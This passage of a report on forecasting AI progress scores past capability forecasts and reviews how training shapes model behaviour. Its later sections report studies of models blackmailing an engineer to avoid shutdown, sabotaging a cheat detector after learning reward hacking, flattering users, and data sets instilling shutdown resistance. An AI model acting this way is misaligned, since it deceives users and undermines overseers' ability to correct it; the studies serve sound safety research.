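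The published scores fit other explanations. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models also doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace of improvement rose by a similar factor. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

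dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matches the data well. A one-time jump from a larger model would not repeat every year, so less of the acceleration would be left for AI research to explain.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic's gain came from adopting reinforcement learning late, its scores should continue along the new, steeper line. If AI is increasingly speeding up the research, the line should keep getting steeper. Epoch AI also found that the measures that had accelerated were mostly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easier because answers can be checked automatically. That fits the reinforcement-learning explanation well, but AI that had become much better at programming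 would also be more useful to AI researchers.

### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. If training computation grows at the rate g and the compute multiplier at the rate a, effective compute grows at g + a. For effective compute to grow twice as fast while computation keeps growing at g, the multiplier must grow at g + 2a, which is 2 + g/a times its old rate. Algorithmic progress must then be 3 times as fast if g equals a, and 2.5 times as fast if g is half of a. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

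Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computation for experiments)

If the amount of computation stays the same, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. New improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

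Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence, because of its size, its wording and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up. A controlled trial would be better, but METR's trial with software developers has become unreliable because some developers declined to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

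Better AI could speed up the research that produces the next improvement. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose a company now makes what used to be a year's progress in six months. Each further step of that size makes research s times faster, but the next step requires d times as much research. The steps then take:

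6, 6(d/s), 6(d/s)², … months

If s = 2 and d = 1, successive steps take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the total never reaches 12 months, however many steps follow. Some limit outside the model would have to stop the process. If s and d are equal, every step takes six months, so progress stays at twice the old pace. If d/s = 1.2, the steps take 6, 7.2 and 8.6 months, and the acceleration fades.

The argument for bottlenecks is that d will catch up with s, or that something other than labour will limit research. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and computation roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. The number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

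Experiments could limit the pace of research more than Cotra's square-root formula implies. In that formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computation, so ten times the labour makes research 3.2 times faster and a hundred times the labour makes it ten times faster. But suppose half the time in every project is spent waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten. Ten times the labour would then cut a ten-week project to five and a half weeks, and no amount of labour could cut it below five. If algorithmic progress at Anthropic is 2.5 times as fast as before, unavoidable waiting can have taken at most 40% of the time under the old pace. If it took the full 40%, the total acceleration could not exceed 2.5 times unless the company bought more computation or found ways to learn from smaller experiments.

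Judgement could be another bottleneck. If AI writes and runs experiments quickly but people still have to choose which ones are worth doing, those choices will take up a growing share of each project's time. METR's tests of evaluation design suggest that models were only beginning to do such work adequately in late 2026. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

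## Scoring past forecasts of AI progress

It is too early to tell whether AI research will keep accelerating, but many older forecasts about AI can now be checked. The size and direction of their errors help an operator decide how much to trust new forecasts.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster has to fix the question and the rule for deciding its answer in advance. Even a carefully worded question can fail. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, including whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its models' powers of persuasion. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, OpenAI dropped that category in April, so the question had no answer.

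The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Each forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium. OpenAI did, so the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The median was 65% for a similar rise in model autonomy and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological and nuclear risk. Both happened, for scores of 0.12 and 0.49. The average of the three scores is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three related questions about one company are too few to judge forecasting skill.

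With more forecasts, an assessor can check calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, and about 90% of outcomes fall inside that forecaster's 90% intervals. A count of hits is not enough to judge a forecaster. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its forecasts from 2018 to 2025, but whether that record is good depends on how likely each event seemed at the time.

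The assessor should also check whether the errors are mostly in the same direction. Someone whose forecasts are always 10 points too low can add 10 points to the next one. If some forecasts are too high and others too low, the forecaster can only widen the interval.

### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was then 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.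 Progress was somewhat slower than they expected on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

The forecasters had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly bold. Google released Minerva, which passed 50%, on the day the 2022 questions closed. If Google had released it a day later, the forecasts would have looked much more accurate, even though AI would have been just as advanced.

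Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval forecasters could enter, which partly explains why their forecast missed. But Steinhardt also paid a respected group, Samotsvety, for a separate forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave roughly a 75% chance that the best MATH score would be below 50.3% in 2026.

Steinhardt then made forecasts for June 2023 and did better. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters missed on MMLU again. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) also compares forecasts for MATH in 2024. Steinhardt's 95th percentile was 97.5%, while that of AI experts in another contest was 95%, and the higher limit looked less likely to be exceeded. Steinhardt attributes the difference mainly to practice at calibration, since most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval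 has to be.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included 169 subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds three other AI benchmarks on which progress also beat expectations. Across all four, superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Steinhardt points out that some of the experts' advantage may have come from knowing about Minerva sooner.

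On the 38 resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. They were also too optimistic about some technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 earlier AI questions that had resolved and found that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance, with no obvious pattern in the biggest misses.

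### Forecasts for 2025

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores with a formula instead of judgement. They fitted a line to predict models' Elo ratings, which reflect how often users prefer one model's answers to another's, from their release dates. They then used an S-curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the AI Digest survey's medians for the end of 2025. For the first two benchmarks, it gives their forecasts for well-elicited agents.

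| Benchmark | Score before the survey | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

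Both methods overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and greatly underestimated them on Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on such a test. That expectation cannot fully explain the Cybench error, because the formula did not include it and was wrong by nearly the same amount.

On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a human expert, the survey's forecast was almost exactly right and the formula's was far too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be conservative, since they had fitted them mostly to models from before the shift to long reasoning. Their best guess was that models would reach 1 in December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The outcome fell inside that interval, but a range of nearly eight years is little help to an operator planning safeguards.

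Respondents did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the corrected figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

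### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known forecast of rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that describes AI development from 2025 to the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted.

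AI's contribution to AI research also lagged the forecast. By the end of 2025, the group's estimate of the speed-up had only reached about the level it had assumed for the start of the scenario. The group had expected coding agents to take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack, but did not find especially heavy use of this kind. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the grading, used newer data to raise their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% of the scenario's.

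Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen reasonable arguments that progress in 2025 might be even faster, with models reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reports that time horizons grew perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump.

The essay *Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that AI would match human abilities generally by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of the essay's major predictions as on track, four as unsettled, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

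### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours. She assumed two doublings a year, close to the trend since 2019, which gives 20 hours. She then added a little for signs of faster growth.

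A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. She calculated that extending the trend from 2025 alone, a doubling every 3.5 months, would have given a forecast of 54 hours. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

Cotra's revision may have been a larger mistake than the January forecast it replaced. METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's January median. The comparison is rough because METR had by then moved to new, harder tasks, and the year is not over. But the February estimate that prompted the revision was also very uncertain.

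For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May how long a task AI models would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the rise the experts expected over eight months happened within three weeks.

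### The surprise in mathematics

The mathematical results of 2026 test whether anyone foresaw an abrupt gain in one field. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196*. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the forum writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a full year.

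The survey's forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but it gave no indication of this. FrontierMath problems have known answers, and a model can solve some and fail others, so its average score can rise gradually. A famous open problem counts only when it is fully solved, so a model can improve a great deal before it solves one, as with the ten-step tasks described earlier.

In January, Cotra predicted that AI would probably solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, but would probably still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She was roughly 80% confident in each prediction. The autumn results went far beyond such a paper, so the second prediction has a Brier score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.

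Cotra expected about one in five of the predictions on that list to be wrong, so a single miss is not a sign of bad calibration. The score also understates the surprise, because proving a minor but publishable theorem would have counted the same as proving the Riemann hypothesis. An operator that wants warning of an abrupt gain therefore needs forecasts for several levels of achievement, not just the next one.

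People inside the companies seem to have been surprised too. In September, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown discussed the Navier–Stokes result with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and said, "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI" (*Noam Brown*, 2026).

### Current disagreement about dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI will take over AI research moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. One milestone it forecasts is an "automated coder", reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October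 2070.

The largest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February they had rated it as behind on the same measure.

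All of these forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Some of their simple extrapolations, which leave out any further acceleration, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But much of the change in their forecasts is based on METR's heavily redacted report.

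Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped correct the Hoffmann constants, expects slower progress than Kokotajlo. In a November discussion between the two, published by Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

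Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up research when the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can, and that current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear quickly. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence that this feedback loop would continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement.

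Other forecasts cover most of the range between these and extend beyond it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, answering in the spring, gave a median forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work, assuming it comes this century. Some of the gap comes from different definitions, and some from results that came out in the months between the two forecasts.

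The outcome will separate Erdil's and Kokotajlo's scores less than one might expect. If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as 50%, his Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not the explosion happens by 2029. Erdil's will be 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Erdil has also made predictions for 2027 that are easier to check: AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Getting these right would be only weak evidence that he is right about 2040, because short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

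### How wide the error bars should be

The 2025 survey gives a rough guide to the error in forecasting a benchmark score one year ahead. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average and by 20 at most. An operator that expects a score of 60% should therefore plan for anything from 40% to 80%. That range would have been too narrow for MATH in 2022, when the forecast missed by 38 points.

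Errors in timing are larger relative to the forecast. The MATH forecasters expected a score above 50% after nearly four years, and it took under one. Pimpale and colleagues expected expert-level RE-Bench scores after 21 months, and models reached them in ten or less. *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Progress has run at 65% of its forecast pace, so each step takes about one and a half times as long as forecast. With errors of the same proportions, an ability that an operator expects in two years could arrive in as little as five or six months or take three years. These are some of the most striking misses on record, so most forecasts should be more accurate, but operators have to prepare for the bad ones too.

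Small probabilities need similar caution. Forecasters gave 2.3% to the Olympiad gold medal and under 4% to the current speed-up in research, and both happened, if METR's estimate is right. These two cases don't show that every 3% forecast is wrong, because people remember the unlikely events that happened and forget the many that didn't. Still, an operator should not drop a safeguard because forecasters consider an ability very unlikely within the year.

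The operator also cannot rely on forecast errors to cancel out across abilities. Results on all four AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament exceeded expectations, probably because the same advances in language models raised several of them at once. If models are better than expected at programming, the operator should also raise the upper end of its estimates for hacking before the next round of tests.

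## Predicting behaviour from training

A system's propensities may be no easier to foresee than its capabilities, even though the operator chooses the examples and rewards that shape its behaviour. Training checks behaviour only in the situations it covers, and a system in use encounters many others. Forecasting a propensity therefore means forecasting generalisation, the way behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations.

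### Many rules fit the same training data

Suppose an operator trains an agent to tidy a computer. In every training example, the files that the user agreed to delete are in the temporary folder, and the files that the user wants to keep are somewhere else. The agent gets full marks if it deletes the right files. Four different rules would earn full marks:

| Rule | Temporary, user agreed (in training) | Elsewhere, user did not agree (in training) | Temporary, user did not agree (new) | Elsewhere, user agreed (new) |
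| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete if the user agreed | Delete | Keep | Keep | Delete |
| Delete if temporary | Delete | Keep | Delete | Keep |
| Delete only if both are true | Delete | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Delete if either is true | Delete | Keep | Delete | Delete |

Two yes-or-no features make four kinds of file. Training determines what to do with two of them, which leaves 2² = 4 possible rules for the other two. All four rules have the same loss, so gradient descent on that loss doesn't favour the one the operator had in mind. With ten features there are 1,024 kinds of file, and even if training covered 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ rules (about 17 million) would still fit.

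The operator could add a temporary file that the user wants to keep, which would rule out "delete if temporary" and "delete if either is true". But the operator has to think of the distinction first, and nobody can list all the features a language model might pick up from its training text.

However, the rule the model learns depends on what it learned earlier and on which rule training reaches most easily, rather than on chance. Models trained on the same data set may therefore generalise in much the same way each time, which makes prediction possible in principle.

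### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a case of unexpected generalisation in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. Then they asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight hand-picked questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o almost never answered like this. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

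In one control, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce broad misconduct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the most informative control, which used the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misconduct largely disappeared, so the code alone did not cause it. The misconduct seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant, since someone who hides a security hole from a customer is probably malicious, unlike someone who writes one for a class.

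Before publishing, Betley's team showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising. Rating surprise is a less precise test than giving a probability, but asking before publication avoided the usual problem that people find a result obvious once they know it.

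*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the original study. Training on data other than code can also produce it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on 168 prompts outside the subject they had trained on. These rates are only comparable within a study. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different AI judge or threshold. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish misconduct from a general loss of ability.

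One explanation is that the model has already learned from pretraining text to imitate many kinds of character. "Write insecure code when asked for code" and "behave like a malicious person" both fit the fine-tuning examples, and the model may need only a small change to adopt the malicious character everywhere. The persona study supports this explanation. It found a pattern of internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common and that was present before any fine-tuning. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. In a model with no bad training, the rate rose the more of the pattern was added, to as much as 45.4%. The study also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misconduct worse.

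Other researchers attribute the effect to ordinary learning from data or to the geometry of the model's internals, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still called the question contested in November 2026. An operator could forecast the effect without a settled theory if it were regular enough. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some regularity. They varied the learning schedule of a narrow fine-tuning run and found no strong run that matched the training loss and behaved better elsewhere. They could also predict how well aligned a model's answer to a test question would be after fine-tuning, using the model's internal activity on that question before fine-tuning.

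### How exploiting rewards spreads

The insecure code was an artificial data set, but reinforcement learning can produce something similar by accident. If a scoring procedure has a flaw, a model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, as the model steering the boat in OpenAI's racing game did.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tests also misbehaves in other ways. They gave a pretrained model documents describing such cheats, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic exercises that they knew were open to them. One such cheat is to make the program exit early with a signal that makes the tests appear to have passed. Around the time the model began to cheat regularly, it also began to misbehave more on unrelated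 tests. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Standard post-training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it kept misbehaving in agent tasks.

Preventing the cheating stopped the spread, and more varied safety training also helped. A third, more surprising remedy was to add a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The security-course control suggests this happened because using an exploit the operator has permitted no longer fits the rule "ignore what the operator wants".

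The experiment is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the cheats and picked exercises where the cheats would work. It is better evidence about what happens after a model learns to cheat. An operator that finds exploits in its own training records has good reason to test for other misconduct, including in kinds of work where the model had looked safe.

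### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, including by endorsing their anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account, attributes the flattery partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

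Some invented scores show how a modest change in rewards can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on user ratings, the totals are:

- honest: 0.8 + 0.5w
- flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

The honest answer wins while w is below 0.5, and the flattering one wins above it. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't change which answer wins, but raising it further to 0.6 does. An operator who had seen the earlier increases do no harm would have had little warning of the change.

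OpenAI tested the update, and its standard evaluations looked good. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although it was already studying related problems, and it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard anyway, because it measured whether people liked the answers, which is close to what the new reward had trained the model to achieve.

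### Training on reasons

Operators also succeed in shaping behaviour on purpose. The best-documented case began in 2025, when Anthropic reported that its own and other companies' models sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure in Claude mostly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that when Claude acted as an agent, it fell back on what pretraining text had taught it about how AI characters act in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

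The team first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined to do the harmful thing in situations closely resembling the tests. Averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers in which the assistant also explained its reasons, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, a total of 85 million tokens, the rate fell to about 1%.

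A quite different data set of 3 million tokens did equally well. In its examples, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Most of the improvement came from the quality of that advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this rewriting step, the rate went back up to 19%.

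The advice data set is better evidence of generalisation because it contains no agents and no temptations like those in the tests. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated audit. Anthropic had earlier trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitation dilemmas, which brought its blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Training on the test can therefore leave an operator worse informed, because the model then passes the test even though most of the problem remains.

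Training on text other than conversations also helped. In one experiment, documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AI characters who behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in exercises that encourage it. They needed many experiments to find out how to shape the behaviour, and several of the results surprised them, including how little the first remedy achieved.

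### Repairing failures by search

AI agents can now run many of those experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of five agents that worked on ten failures in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, read the results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or see the test questions.

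The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raised a safety score from 0.6 to 0.9 closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks for each failure. The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve every benchmark to get a positive score.

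For all ten failures, the leading method also improved a benchmark the agents had never worked on, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. That comparison favours the agents because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

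This is good evidence that an operator can reduce a failure it knows how to measure, but not that anyone can predict which method will work, because the agents found theirs by trying many.

### When alignment training does not carry over

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, is less hopeful about such training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement by people with access to the models rather than a measured rate, but Kutasov's results include an example. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe themselves, and the gap remained in Opus 4.5.

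Two studies also disagree about how much training on documents about AI affects a model's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much of the pretraining text for 6.9-billion-parameter models described AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and post-training weakened the effect without removing it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested documents from the same project on an OpenAI model, between pretraining and post-training. Documents about misbehaving AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason at length. Whether the documents described good or bad behaviour made little difference on more realistic tests of conversations and agent work.

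The studies used different models and post-training, and either could account for the disagreement. Kutasov's documents also centred on one detailed character and were followed by conversations meant to bring that character out. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, an operator cannot assume that another company's training method will work on its own model.

### Forecasting the effect of a data set

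A forecast made before training would let the operator drop a harmful data set without paying for the run. The cheapest method is to have someone read the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues tested this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). They used automated search to build 6,575 small data sets of about 150 examples each. The search favoured examples that looked like ordinary post-training data but gave a model one of eight unrelated habits, such as threatening users, recommending drunk driving or resisting shutdown. 21 machine learning researchers read samples from 64 of the sets and picked the habit they expected each set to produce.

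| | Any habit the data produced | The habit the search had aimed for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

Random guessing scores 50% in the middle column because most of the sets produced several habits. That column also overstates the AI forecaster's insight. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended habit, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the sets happened to produce. Giving that answer every time would have scored about 67%, higher than the researchers scored. The right-hand column better measures insight into a particular data set, and there the model was clearly better than people but still wrong 43% of the time.

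The search selected for data whose effects are hard to guess, so forecasts for ordinary data should be better than this. But such data has also been used in real training. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills data set that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, and that turned out after release to have made the model less honest.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast from the model's internal activity instead. They run the untrained model on each example, average its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), and get one vector h for each layer. While the model answers test questions, they add this vector to its activations a:

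new a = a + α·h

The constant α sets the strength of the push. No parameters change. The team tested the method on data sets that appear harmless but give a model a preference for something the data never mention. The table shows the share of answers in which a 14-billion-parameter model named the preferred thing, for example when asked for its favourite animal.

| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
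| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan got the direction right but missed nearly all of the increase, and the one for New York got the direction wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also made the model stop naming New York, so the hidden preference probably did not cause that fall. These results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Wang's team tried several values of α and reported the best result as the forecast. An operator who does not yet know the outcome cannot pick the best value. The data sets contained only biased examples, and the team expects mixtures to be harder. For pandas, the forecast took less than a fifth of the computing time of the fine-tuning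 run it replaced, so it could serve as a rough first screen.

### What an operator learns before and after

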